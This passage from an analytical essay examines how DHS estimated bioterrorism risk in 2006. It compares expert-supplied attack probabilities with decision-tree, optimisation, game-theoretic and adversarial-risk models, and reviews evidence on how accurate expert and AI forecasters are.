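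The department's better argument was that the committee had learned about the main problems at its first meeting. It knew then that analysts were supplying the probabilities of terrorists' choices, that DHS was normalising the results, and that the assessment left out indirect economic losses. The 2006 report could hardly have surprised the committee on these points.

The committee had already made most of its criticisms in the interim report. It wrote that static probabilities were "insufficient to model the behavior of intelligent adversaries", that the calculation of normalised risk was flawed, and that the event-tree method was "not adequate" for choosing between defences. It also warned that it might modify its conclusions. DHS had asked whether the method was an adequate foundation for future work, and the committee answered that it was "adequate but incomplete". The committee's advice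 not to base decisions on the 2006 assessment is compatible with that answer, though much harsher in tone.

The committee mainly added a list of errors. Before issuing its interim report, it had already found the only one that DHS admitted, so it seems to have changed its verdict more because of the argument about intelligent adversaries than because of any mathematical discovery. The committee also noted that DHS had accepted the interim recommendations, but that by the end of its deliberations in May 2007 it had learned of no progress that would make them unnecessary. DHS said it had put several of them into effect in the 2008 assessment and would start considering the longer-range ones in the 2009 budget year. Washburn's opinion lay between the committee's two verdicts. He thought the method was not yet the "rigorous and technically sound" one that the president's directive required, but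 he called the report a remarkable accomplishment, given the size of the task and the time available.

### The seven experts

In May 2008 Ezell and von Winterfeldt wrote to Ralph Cicerone, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, with the results of a poll that DHS had commissioned. They had consulted seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. According to the letter, which DHS later published, five endorsed PRA and event trees: Garrick, Ralph Keeney of Duke University, Elizabeth Paté-Cornell of Stanford, Robin Keller of the University of California, and Henry Willis of the RAND Corporation. The other two, Vicki Bier of the University of Wisconsin and Yacov Haimes of the University of Virginia, had reservations about using PRA alone. They wanted to keep probabilistic analysis but add other approaches, including many the committee had suggested.

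DHS used the poll to argue that the committee had presented one side of an open scientific debate as settled. The poll gives this argument some support, but it was not an independent survey. Ezell and von Winterfeldt had a position to defend, and the note they attached to the letter cites earlier work by Garrick, Paté-Cornell and Willis that used or recommended attack probabilities. The letter does not give the wording of the questions. The experts also may not have known the 2006 assessment, so they answered about PRA in general.

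The five endorsements are compatible with the committee's published recommendation, which would have kept event trees and added other models. Bier and Haimes held nearly the same view. Ezell and von Winterfeldt ended their letter by accepting that the committee's decision trees might be a useful supplement, but said that the trees, like PRA, would first have to prove their value in peer-reviewed publications and in practice.

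## What did the committee want in place of attack probabilities?

The committee proposed three models: Parnell's decision tree, an optimisation model by Brown and two colleagues, and a game that a statistician on the committee had devised with a co-author. As Parnell and colleagues explained in their article, all three output the actions that would best serve terrorists' aims.

In the seventh chapter of its report, the National Research Council committee wrote that each of the models might be inadequate on its own, but that a suitable combination, possibly with other models, could satisfy its recommendations. It also suggested red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to beat the defence. Red teaming is an inexpensive way to find overlooked weaknesses, but it does not show which weaknesses officials should spend money on.

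### A tree with the attacker's choices left open

Parnell's model kept much of Battelle's event tree but turned it into a decision tree, a branching diagram in which some branch points are choices, and the analyst assumes that the chooser takes whichever branch serves them best. The committee listed four changes to the 2006 tree:

- At every terrorist decision, replace the experts' probabilities with a rule that the attacker takes the branch with the highest expected damage.
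- For chance events, use single probabilities and not ranges.
- Remove the stages for how often groups attack and for repeated attacks.
- Use a simple model of random consequences at the end of the tree.

The analyst solves the tree backwards from its ends, averaging the outcomes at each chance event and keeping only the most damaging branch at each decision. Suppose one agent would kill 3,000 people, but the authorities stop 70% of attempts to use it. Another would kill 1,000, and they stop 40%. The expected deaths are 900 and 600, so the attacker picks the first agent. If better surveillance lets the authorities stop 85% of attempts with the first agent, its expected deaths fall to 450 and the attacker switches to the second. The surveillance saves 300 lives per attempt, not the 450 it would save if the attacker didn't switch, and the analyst can work this out without asking experts how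 terrorists would react.

The tree shows the attack from the terrorist's point of view, so American actions appear in it as chance events. A terrorist does not know, for example, whether the police will intercept a shipment. After deciding on a new defence, DHS could change the probabilities of these events and run the model again.

Without the stage that estimates how often groups attack, the model gives only the damage to expect *if* someone attacks. This is enough to compare two vaccines, but not to decide whether biodefence deserves more money than, say, flood barriers.

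Parnell developed the idea further with two colleagues at West Point, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley, in an article published in January 2010. According to Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), they concluded that the standard analysis, which relies on probabilities of uncertain hazards, may not capture the effect of an intelligent attacker's intent. A worked model can support this conclusion about methods, but it cannot show which attacks real terrorists prefer.

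### Invest, attack, mitigate

Brown and his colleagues Matthew Carlyle and Kevin Wood had worked on military models in which the United States was the attacker. After 2001 they reversed the roles. They and their students carried out more than a hundred studies of weak points in infrastructure, including electrical grids. For DHS, Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, proposed a model with three steps. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever the investment has made available:

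minimum over defences [ maximum over attacks ( minimum over responses (damage left) ) ]

They assumed that the attacker sees the defender's first step, because the defender cannot hide spending on this scale from taxpayers. For example, the defender might stockpile a vaccine, the attacker might release a germ, and the defender would then distribute the vaccine if it works against that germ.

Their appendix includes a small example with three attacks and three defence programmes, which cost 2, 3 and 5 units. The table shows the damage before any response for the combinations of programmes that cost 5 units or less.

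| Programmes bought | Cost | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| First | 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Second | 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| First and second | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The first programme halves the damage from attack 2, but the attacker can still do 10 units of damage with attack 1. An analyst who gave each attack a fixed probability of one third would think the programme had cut the expected damage from 10 to 7.3.

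With a budget of 3, the defender does best to buy the second programme, which allows two responses after an attack. One cuts the damage from attacks 2 and 3 by 1 unit each. The other cuts only the damage from attack 2, by 2 units. Either response alone leaves a worst case of 7, but an equal mix reduces the damage from attacks 2 and 3 to 6.5 each. The attacker's best reply is to choose attack 2 or attack 3 with probability 0.5 each, and these are the attack probabilities the committee wanted as outputs.

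These probabilities are the mix of attacks that would leave this defender worst off, not forecasts. They depend on the assumption that the defender must choose a response without knowing which attack has happened. If the defender could tell, and used the better response in full, all three attacks would do exactly 6 units of damage. The attacker would then have no reason to prefer any of them, and the model would give no particular probabilities.

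Brown and colleagues acknowledged that their model overestimates the attacker. It lets attackers divide their effort among several attacks in any proportion, when real terrorists may have to develop a weapon fully or not at all. They could not say in general how large the overestimate is. The overestimate could grow if DHS applied the method to the whole 2006 tree, because the analyst would have to move all the attacker's choices ahead of all the defender's. They proved that this does not change the answer when every choice can be fractional, but warned that otherwise each stage moved could make the results less informative. The order hardly matters if the attacker loads a germ onto a truck and the police then decide whether to set up roadblocks, which work against any germ, but it matters a great deal if officials have to commit to a vaccine before they know which germ the attacker has released.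 The committee's chapter presents the proof more confidently, as a way to solve the full tree in three stages.

The model also needs experts, but instead of attack probabilities they would estimate the damage from each attack against each defence, and the money, skills and time that each step of an attack would take. According to Brown and colleagues, the experts for the 2006 assessment had already reasoned about terrorists' resources in this way before converting their conclusions into a few probability classes, such as 0.2 for "not likely". The new model would use that reasoning directly.

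### A game with uncertain costs

The third proposal deals with a defender who is unsure how much damage each attack would do. David Banks, the committee's statistician from Duke University, and Steven Anderson of the Food and Drug Administration had worked it out for smallpox in a 2006 book chapter, *Combining Game Theory and Risk Analysis in Counterterrorism*, which the committee reprinted. The chapter tabulates the costs of four defences that American officials had debated in 2002, each under no attack, a single attack and several attacks. Few of these 12 costs were known exactly. The contract for a new vaccine was fixed at $512 million, but the cost of false alarms from a system for spotting outbreaks depended on how many there would be, perhaps 60 in five years at about $500,000 each.

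They therefore used a computer to draw 100 versions of the table from experts' ranges, and found the best defence in each under two rules. The minimax rule picks the defence whose worst outcome is least bad. The other rule picks the defence with the lowest expected cost, so they had to supply the probability of each kind of attack given each defence. They tried three sets of probabilities. If the government only stockpiled vaccine, the chance of no attack was 95% in the baseline set, 70% in the pessimistic set and 98% in the optimistic set. The table shows how many times out of 100 each defence came out best.

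| Defence | Minimax | Baseline probabilities | Pessimistic probabilities | Optimistic probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile vaccine | 9 | 96 | 15 | 100 |
| Also watch for outbreaks | 24 | 2 | 29 | 0 |
| Also vaccinate key staff | 26 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Vaccinate nearly everyone | 41 | 2 | 16 | 0 |

Minimax produced no clear winner. Banks and Anderson thought this might be fortunate, because it left officials free to use their own judgement. They also doubted that minimax was realistic here, because it assumes that each side chooses without knowing the other's choice, and the United States had debated its smallpox plans in public. But the other rule needs attack probabilities as inputs, and the best defence changed with them. Although the committee's comparison of its models lists the probabilities of terrorists' actions as outputs of game theory, this is true only of minimax in the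 committee's own example.

The difference between the columns also shows how much the choice of precaution depends on the chance of an attack. An attacker who wants to do the most damage will presumably never choose "no attack", so minimax gives that possibility no weight. With a 95% chance of no attack, the cheapest precaution nearly always wins. Banks and Anderson offered their figures only as an illustration, and warned that it could be "completely misleading" to consider smallpox alone when terrorists could use truck bombs or other diseases.

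### One defence against three attackers

A simpler example shows how much the choice of method can change the estimated value of a defence. Suppose agent A1 would kill 1,000 people and agent A2 would kill 10,000. Experts give A1 a probability of 0.9 and A2 a probability of 0.1. The government can buy a defence that cuts the deaths from A2 to 800.

| Assumption about the attacker | Expected deaths without the defence | Expected deaths with it | Lives saved |
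|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses with the experts' fixed probabilities | 1,900 | 980 | 920 |
| Knows the true figures and maximises deaths | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Maximises deaths but wrongly believes A2 is weak | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The second attacker uses A2 when there is no defence and switches to A1 when there is. The third uses A1 either way, so the defence makes no difference.

Nearly all the gap between 920 and 9,000 comes from different assumptions about what attackers would do without the defence. The experts think attackers would rarely choose A2, while a model of a damage-maximising attacker assumes they always would. The experts' failure to allow for switching explains very little of the gap. If attackers would otherwise use A2 a tenth of the time, as the experts believe, and all of these attackers see the defence and switch to A1, the defence saves 9,000 lives in a tenth of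 cases. That is 900 on average, almost the same as 920. Switching matters much more when the alternative is almost as deadly, as in the earlier case of two agents that each killed 1,000 people, where it removed the whole benefit of a vaccine.

### Is the worst case a good guide?

DHS had objected that the models amounted to worst-case planning, because terrorists would not know which choices would do the most harm. It also doubted that a terrorist organisation's aims could be reduced to a single quantity to maximise. A realistic model would have to use "perceived consequences", the harm that terrorists *think* each option would do. DHS said this would require another layer of data about the adversary, which did not exist. Ezell, Bennett and their co-authors raised similar objections in their 2010 article.

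Parnell's tree partly addresses the point about technical difficulty. If attempts to use A2 failed 19 times out of 20, its expected deaths would be 500, and a damage-maximising attacker would prefer A1. But this holds only if the attacker knows the odds, which DHS doubted. Terrorists may learn them, since they can research different attacks before deciding, as Brown and Cox later stressed.

Planning for the worst case can also leave smaller attacks open. Suppose that for the same money the government could cut the deaths from A1 from 1,000 to 100, without changing the deaths from A2. This would save no one if the attacker knows the true figures, because he would use A2 anyway, so the committee's models would favour the defence against A2. But if the attacker thinks A2 would kill only 50 people, defending against A1 saves 900 lives and defending against A2 saves none. On the experts' fixed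 probabilities the two defences are close, with an expected 810 lives saved by defending against A1 and 920 by defending against A2.

A small change to the example supports the committee's position. If the attacker thinks A2 would kill 500 people instead of 50, defending against A1 makes A2 look like the better weapon. The attacker switches to A2, and 10,000 people die. So defending against the likelier attack can be disastrous if a much deadlier one is left open and the defender has misjudged the attacker's beliefs only slightly.

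The National Research Council committee had two answers to the objection that this was worst-case planning. It agreed that Brown's model was very conservative, because the defender has to protect against the worst possible attacks, "but that is what good management does". It also argued that attackers who want something other than maximum damage will do less of the harm the defender is trying to prevent. It cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence that this group wanted to do as much damage as it could, but accepted that other terrorists might have different priorities.

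The second answer is correct but limited. With the defence against A2 in place, none of the three attackers in the table can kill more than 1,000 people per attack, whatever they want or believe. But this is a limit on the deaths that remain, and it doesn't show how many lives the defence has saved, which could be 9,000 or none. So the models assume the worst about the danger, which can make spending on defence look more valuable than it is. This may not matter to an official who has to choose between vaccines and cannot tolerate a catastrophe, but it matters a lot to one who is deciding whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The limit also covers only the attacks on the analyst's list and the kinds of harm the analyst counts. A group that set out to ruin farmers could do enormous damage without killing anyone, which is one reason the committee wanted DHS to include economic and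 agricultural losses.

In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) note that an analyst can treat terrorists' decisions either as uncertainties for the defender or as choices by the attacker. They compared the two approaches by applying event trees, decision trees, game theory and combinations of them to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material.

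One of the combined methods, adversarial risk analysis, answers part of DHS's objection. The analyst models the attacker's decision, as the committee wanted, but treats the attacker's aims and beliefs as uncertain. A computer draws many possible sets of aims and beliefs and finds the best attack for each. The probability of an attack is the share of draws in which it is the best one. Suppose the attacker knows how deadly A2 is in 30% of the draws and thinks it weak in the rest. The probability of an attack with A2 is then 0.3 without the defence, and the defence saves 2,700 lives on average. Rios and Rios Insua explored the method's use on such problems in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. A later article, *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance*, describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that does not assume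 common knowledge, so the analyst need not suppose that each side knows the other's aims.

This method calculates the attack probability, as the committee wanted. But the 30% is an input that has to come from someone's judgement about what terrorists know. The method helps only if experts can judge terrorists' knowledge and aims better than they can predict which attack terrorists will choose.

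## Can experts put useful probabilities on an attacker's choices?

*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) makes the fullest argument for asking experts how likely an attacker's choices are. It defines PRA as any probabilistic approach that uses tools such as event trees and decision trees. This definition makes PRA easier to defend because it also covers Parnell's alternative to the 2006 assessment. The real disagreement is about whether an analyst may start from an expert's probability that terrorists will make a particular choice.

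### Degrees of belief

Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails by watching a thousand of them, but nobody can rerun a terrorist group's decision a thousand times. If probabilities were only long-run frequencies, it would make little sense to give one to a single choice. Ezell and colleagues reply by quoting the engineer George Apostolakis: "Probability is always a measure of degree of belief." On this view, an engineer who gives an untried pump a 5% chance of failing and an analyst who gives a group a 5% chance of attacking are both stating how strongly they believe something, given what they know.

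Probabilities that express an expert's beliefs must still be coherent, meaning that nobody can exploit them for a guaranteed profit. This applies to an attacker's choices as much as to pump failures. Suppose an expert would pay 40 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a group attacks this year, and 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. Anyone who sells the expert both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens. For the expert's probabilities to be coherent, the two prices must add up to $1.

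Brown and Cox grant most of this. They write that the logic "seems impeccable for a single decisionmaker", as long as the answers do not depend on how finely someone divides the options. They have doubts about cases where an official has to act on an expert's beliefs. The betting argument gives the official no reason to trust those beliefs, because an expert can coherently put a 90% chance on a smallpox attack next week and 10% on no attack.

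### Reassessing after each defence

Critics complain that fixed probabilities ignore how attackers react to new defences. Ezell and colleagues answer that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows, including the defences now in place. They say analysts should start from this baseline and reassess the probabilities whenever the defences change. Their example is devices that protect airliners against shoulder-fired missiles. Von Winterfeldt and a co-author had judged that these devices would strongly deter terrorists from using such missiles.

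Suppose experts give a 10% chance to a missile attack and a 5% chance to a bombing, either of which would cost $1 billion. The government can buy a device that halves the loss from a missile attack. The experts reassess and think the device would also cut the chance of a missile attack to 2%.

| Assumption | Missile attack | Bombing | Expected loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No device | 10% | 5% | $150 million | – |
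| Device, probabilities not reassessed | 10% | 5% | $100 million | $50 million |
| Device, deterred attackers give up | 2% | 5% | $60 million | $90 million |
| Device, deterred attackers all switch to bombs | 2% | 13% | $140 million | $10 million |

So an event tree can represent an attacker switching plans if experts reassess the probabilities for each set of defences, and the committee's objection does not rule out attack probabilities in principle. But in the 2006 assessment, analysts set the probabilities once for five years. Reassessment would also take a lot of work, because ten possible defences can be bought in 1,024 combinations and experts would have to think about each one that officials seriously considered. Parnell's tree works out the attacker's new choice automatically, but it has to assume what the attacker wants.

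Ezell and colleagues also caution that it is next to impossible to find out whether terrorists have noticed a new defence and changed their plans because of it. They therefore suggest showing officials the reassessed risks alongside the baseline. This is honest, but in the example it leaves an official with savings of $50 million on the baseline probabilities and anything from $10 million to $90 million on the reassessed ones. They also list four ways to model attackers and defenders, including a decision tree in which the defender chooses and the attacker's response is uncertain, and conclude that none is "correct".

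They also claim there is "no fundamental difference" between conditioning probabilities in this way for terrorists and for engineered systems. Brown and Cox reject this, because an attacker may act on information the defender does not have.

### Ratios and words

Like Battelle in 2008, Ezell and colleagues prefer to ask experts for comparisons. An expert may be unable to say how likely a group is to attack the United States with nuclear materials in the next ten years. But they may be confident that a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material taken from a hospital or similar source, is more likely than an improvised nuclear device, because it is easier to make.

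Relative likelihoods suit a ranking like the one in the 2006 assessment, but they don't determine absolute probabilities. If a dirty bomb is 20 times as likely as a nuclear device, the two probabilities could be 20% and 1%, or 0.2% and 0.01%. Ezell and colleagues also want to use expected losses to judge the benefits of countermeasures, which requires absolute probabilities.

Their other argument is that the government already relies on judgements about adversaries, but expresses them in words. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia that year by the Soviet Union's satellites as "a serious possibility". *Words of Estimative Probability*, by Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the estimate, recounts that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack.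 This jolted the planner, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

A vague phrase misled President Kennedy about the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. According to *Value of Precision* (2017), military planners gave the invasion about a 30% chance of success, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance". The person who wrote the phrase expected readers to take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

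These cases are a strong argument for using numbers, although a number would have exposed the disagreement on Kent's board without settling it. They are a weaker argument for putting a number on everything, which Kent did not think analysts could do. He wanted odds where evidence supported them, as he thought it did for Yugoslavia. But in many of the most important cases, he wrote, an analyst can only say that something is possible, because the other side may be hiding its plans or may not have made up its mind. On the degree-of-belief view, an analyst can give a number even then. However, readers cannot tell a number based on good evidence from one based on none unless the analyst also gives an honest range.

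### What Tetlock found

Brown and Cox write that research "abundantly confirms" that the best experts cannot usefully predict what other nations, combatants or political leaders will do, and that experts' probabilities for such events tend to be "slightly less useful than purely random guesses". Their only source is *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Their reference links to *The New Yorker*, so they may have relied on the magazine's account of the book.

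The book's average result was slightly better than they say. Tetlock asked about 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including political scientists, economists and intelligence analysts, for some 28,000 predictions over many years. (A review of *Superforecasting*, a later book Tetlock co-wrote, gives 284 experts and 82,361 predictions. That is about three times as many predictions, probably because the review counts separately the probabilities of a typical question's three outcomes, such as inflation rising, falling or staying the same.) Summarizing the results in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, Gardner and Tetlock (2011) write that the average expert was "only slightly more accurate than random guessing" and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicts more of the same.

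The average also combines two groups with different results. Experts who explained everything with one big idea lost to random guessing "rather soundly", while those who drew on many sources and were less sure of themselves beat it. So Brown and Cox's statement is true of the first group, and it would also be true of the average expert if it compared experts with the simple rule instead of chance.

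The economist Bryan Caplan raised a different objection in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005). Tetlock had left out questions that experts would have found too easy, so his results show how experts do on difficult and controversial questions, not on those where they agree. This objection matters less for terrorism, where nearly all the questions are difficult.

Overconfidence is a bigger problem for the defenders of PRA. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that when experts were 90% sure of an event, it happened only about 70% of the time. The review of *Superforecasting* reports that about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened anyway. Wrongly putting an attack's probability near zero is particularly serious in an assessment of rare disasters, because it removes nearly all of the attack's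 risk from the total.

Officials did no better in a more recent study. Jeffrey Friedman of Dartmouth College analysed more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only about 60% of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). The officials were especially prone to false positives, believing things that were not true. But two minutes of training improved their performance significantly, so some of the overconfidence may come from lack of practice with probabilities.

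### Forecasters who did better

From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran a much larger test, a tournament in which five teams forecast world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in groups, with or without training, and combined their forecasts statistically. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best methods were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts and beat the average of untrained people working alone by 60%. Forecasting skill was also "surprisingly consistent over time", according to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, an article on 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts in the first two years.

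Most of these people were volunteers with no access to secrets. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) provides the closest evidence on professional intelligence analysts. It examines 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts, covering the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a probability in internal versions of their reports. Two specialists from outside the analysts' division then judged whether the events had happened.

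The Canadian analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Mandel and Barnes also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower scores are better, and a 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The analysts scored 0.074, while always forecasting the overall rate at which the events happened would have scored 0.240. By Mandel and Barnes's measure, the forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, against about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's book. The analysts were also underconfident, unlike Tetlock's experts, who were overconfident.

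Working conditions may explain part of the difference. Tetlock's experts answered anonymously, while the Canadian analysts had to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers. The analysts also chose what to forecast, and Mandel and Barnes left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened. When they included these and gave the unclear outcomes intermediate values, the score worsened only to 0.090. When they instead added forecasts with words such as "could" or "might", and counted these as 50%, it was 0.097.

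*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* found that the results also held up in a larger set of 2,013 forecasts, which were made in words and which the researchers translated into numbers. It found no support for the idea that the analysts had done well mainly because the topics were easy. But all of this evidence comes from one country's programme. Most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy and so do not know how good their forecasts are, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) point out in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*.

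AI systems have since caught up with the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best language model scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, a test of questions about future events, where lower scores are better. Superforecasters, the top performers from the Good Judgment Project and its successors, scored 0.081. A month later the investment firm Bridgewater described a system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) that equalled the superforecasters, and by July 2026 leading models had matched them on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

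For some questions, ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* in August 2026 that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters, human or machine, had clearly beaten that price. AI would therefore be a cheap way to get good forecasts from public information, but a terrorist cell's plans are not public and have no market price.

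### From common events to rare attacks

This evidence refutes the claim that experts do no better than chance, but nearly all of it concerns events much more common than a biological attack. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the tournament's organisers chose questions that had a reasonable answer between 10% and 90% and would mostly be settled in a month to a year. In the Canadian study, always giving the overall rate scored 0.240, which implies that the events happened about 40% or about 60% of the time.

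The Canadian analysts could not express a 1% chance because their scale had no value between 0 and 1 in 10. Kent's scale was no finer, since the lowest of its five grades, "almost certainly not", meant 7%, give or take 5. Mandel and Barnes also found that making the analysts' forecasts more extreme improved them. Their formula turns a 10% forecast into about 0.8%, which rounds to 0 on the analysts' scale. Rounding to 0 hardly matters for most political questions, but in a risk assessment it would make the expected deaths from an attack zero, however many people the attack could kill.

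Brier scores are also a poor test of low probabilities. Suppose 100 different attacks are possible this year, and one happens. A forecaster who gave each a 1% chance scores 0.0099, and one who gave each a 0.1% chance scores 0.00998. The difference is less than 0.0001, although the second forecaster underestimated the risk tenfold. The gap between superforecasters and the best language model in October 2025 was 0.02, about 250 times as large. Someone could therefore win a forecasting tournament and still be wrong by a factor of ten about the kind of event that dominates a terrorism assessment.

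*Long range subjective probability* (2016) examines estimates that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 of the chances of changes over 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists were better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Governments rarely decide to build a bomb and try to hide it when they do, so this is some evidence that expertise helps predict rare, secret decisions. But a state needs years and large facilities to build a bomb, which gives specialists far more evidence than a small group developing a biological weapon would.

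The evidence is more encouraging for the other kind of probability in the 2006 assessment, the probability that a group that has decided to attack will choose one kind of target over another. These probabilities often fall in the range where forecasters have done well, even if the attack itself is very unlikely. But forecasters need feedback to become reliable. Gardner and Tetlock credit feedback for the accuracy of weather forecasters, who soon learn whether it rained. Experts on bioterrorism get very little feedback. DHS could have tested its panel on the targets and weapons of ordinary terrorist attacks, which happen often enough to score the forecasts, though skill at those might not carry over to bioterrorism.

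## What if the attacker knows more than the defender, or reads the assessment?

Even a skilled forecaster can be wrong about an attacker who has information the forecaster lacks, or who has seen the forecast. In a 2011 article, Brown and Cox used these two possibilities to argue against the claim by Ezell and colleagues that conditioning a probability on what the defender knows works the same way for terrorists as for engineered systems. They argued that even "thoroughly trained, well calibrated, unbiased" experts could give probabilities that lead the defender to protect the wrong thing.

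### An assessment the attacker can read

Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two because they are probably too hard to carry out, so he chooses the third. Whatever order the experts give, the two attacks they call most likely will not happen, and the third will. Brown and Cox call such an estimate self-defeating, because it becomes false when the attacker learns of it and acts on it.

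Estimates can also fulfil themselves. Suppose an attacker has little idea which attack would work and trusts the defender's experts to know, so he attempts whichever one they rank as most likely to succeed. The top-ranked attack is then always the one that happens. Brown and Cox point out that this would be true even if the ranking came from a random number generator.

The experts might produce the same ranking in both cases, but the true risk of each attack would differ because the two attackers follow different decision rules, which pumps and earthquakes don't have.

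If the defender knew which rule either attacker followed, he could publish a ranking and privately know which attack was coming. He could even choose the attack, by ranking the least harmful one third for the first attacker or top for the second. The defender can therefore still hold a correct private probability, even though the published ranking can't be trusted. If he thought the two rules equally likely and was sure the attacker had seen the list, he would privately give 50% to the top attack, 50% to the third and nothing to the rest. This is difficult in practice because defenders rarely know what rule an attacker follows, or whether he has seen anything.

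Secrecy does not fully solve this, because an attacker can learn something from the defences themselves. Brown and Cox mention an attacker who reasons that the defender will give priority to protecting what he values most. The government classified the 2006 report, but its ranking was meant to guide spending, so anyone who followed the budget could have worked out part of it.

### When can a published estimate be right?

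Suppose the government publishes *p*, its estimate of the probability that the next attack will be on a port rather than an airport. Publication affects what attackers do, so the actual probability is a function of the estimate, *f*(*p*). The estimate is accurate only when *f*(*p*) = *p*.

For example, attackers might be somewhat less willing to hit a target that the government has flagged, so that

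*f*(*p*) = 0.9 − 0.5*p*

If the government publishes 80%, the actual probability is 50%. If it publishes 20%, the actual probability is 80%. But if it publishes 60%, the actual probability is 60%, and the estimate stays true after everyone has read it. The government could even find this figure by trial and error. It would publish 80%, see that the right answer was now 50%, publish that, and go on to 65%, 57.5% and 61.25%, getting closer each time. (This assumes that it could observe the actual probability, which for rare attacks it could not.)

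A stable estimate always exists if the actual probability, *f*(*p*), changes without jumps as the published figure, *p*, changes. When *p* is 0, *f*(*p*) is at least *p*, and when *p* is 1, it is at most *p*, so the two must be equal for some *p* from 0 to 1.

If a small change in the published estimate can make the attacker switch targets, there may be no estimate that stays accurate once published. For example, an attacker choosing between a port and an airport might always strike the one with the lower published probability, or the port if they are equal. If the government publishes anything above 50% for the port, he hits the airport. If it publishes 50% or less, he hits the port, so no published figure is accurate. The attacker who picks the third-ranked of five attacks is a similar case, since an accurate assessment would have to give that attack a probability of 1, which would move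 it to the top. An attacker who always picks the top-ranked attack creates the opposite problem, because more than one forecast is accurate. If the government forecasts that he will certainly hit the port, he hits the port, and if it forecasts that he will certainly hit the airport, he hits the airport.

Game theorists deal with this by looking for a pair of strategies in which each side's choice is the best reply to the other's. Rios and Rios Insua describe the solution to one of their models as a fixed point, the same idea as *f*(*p*) = *p*. They also give an example in which a defender divides a fixed amount of resources between two sites, and an attack on a site succeeds with probability 1 minus that site's share. If the attacker knows the division, the defender does best to put half at each site. The attacker then has no reason to prefer either site, so reading the defender's estimate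 cannot give him a reason to change his plan. The defender no longer needs the estimate either, because an attack on either site succeeds half the time. This is probably the best answer to the problem of self-defeating estimates, but it works only where the defender has enough resources to make the targets equally unattractive.

### Two plans and a test

Brown and Cox's main example works even if the defender keeps the assessment secret. An attacker has the resources for plan A or plan B, but not both. Both sides know that A would succeed with a probability of 0.3 and B with a probability of 0.6, and that either would kill a million people if it succeeded without added protection. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack of that kind to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The plans might be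 attacks on two port cities, where the defender can concentrate emergency measures in one or spread them across both.

The attacker cares only about whether the attack succeeds, and the defences reduce deaths without changing the chance of success. So he does not react to the defences, unlike the attackers who switch agents when the government buys a vaccine. This lets Brown and Cox look at the effect of information alone.

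In what they call a traditional analysis, the attacker picks B because it has the better odds. The defender therefore gives B a probability of 1 and defends heavily against it, which leaves 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 120,000 from defending lightly against both.

But suppose the attacker can first find out for certain whether B would work, though he cannot test A. There is a 60% chance that the test shows B will work, in which case he uses it and succeeds. Otherwise he turns to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. With no defence, the expected deaths are 600,000 from B and 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 million = 120,000 from A. Heavy defence against B saves 540,000 lives and light defence against both saves 576,000, so light defence against both is now better by 36,000 lives.

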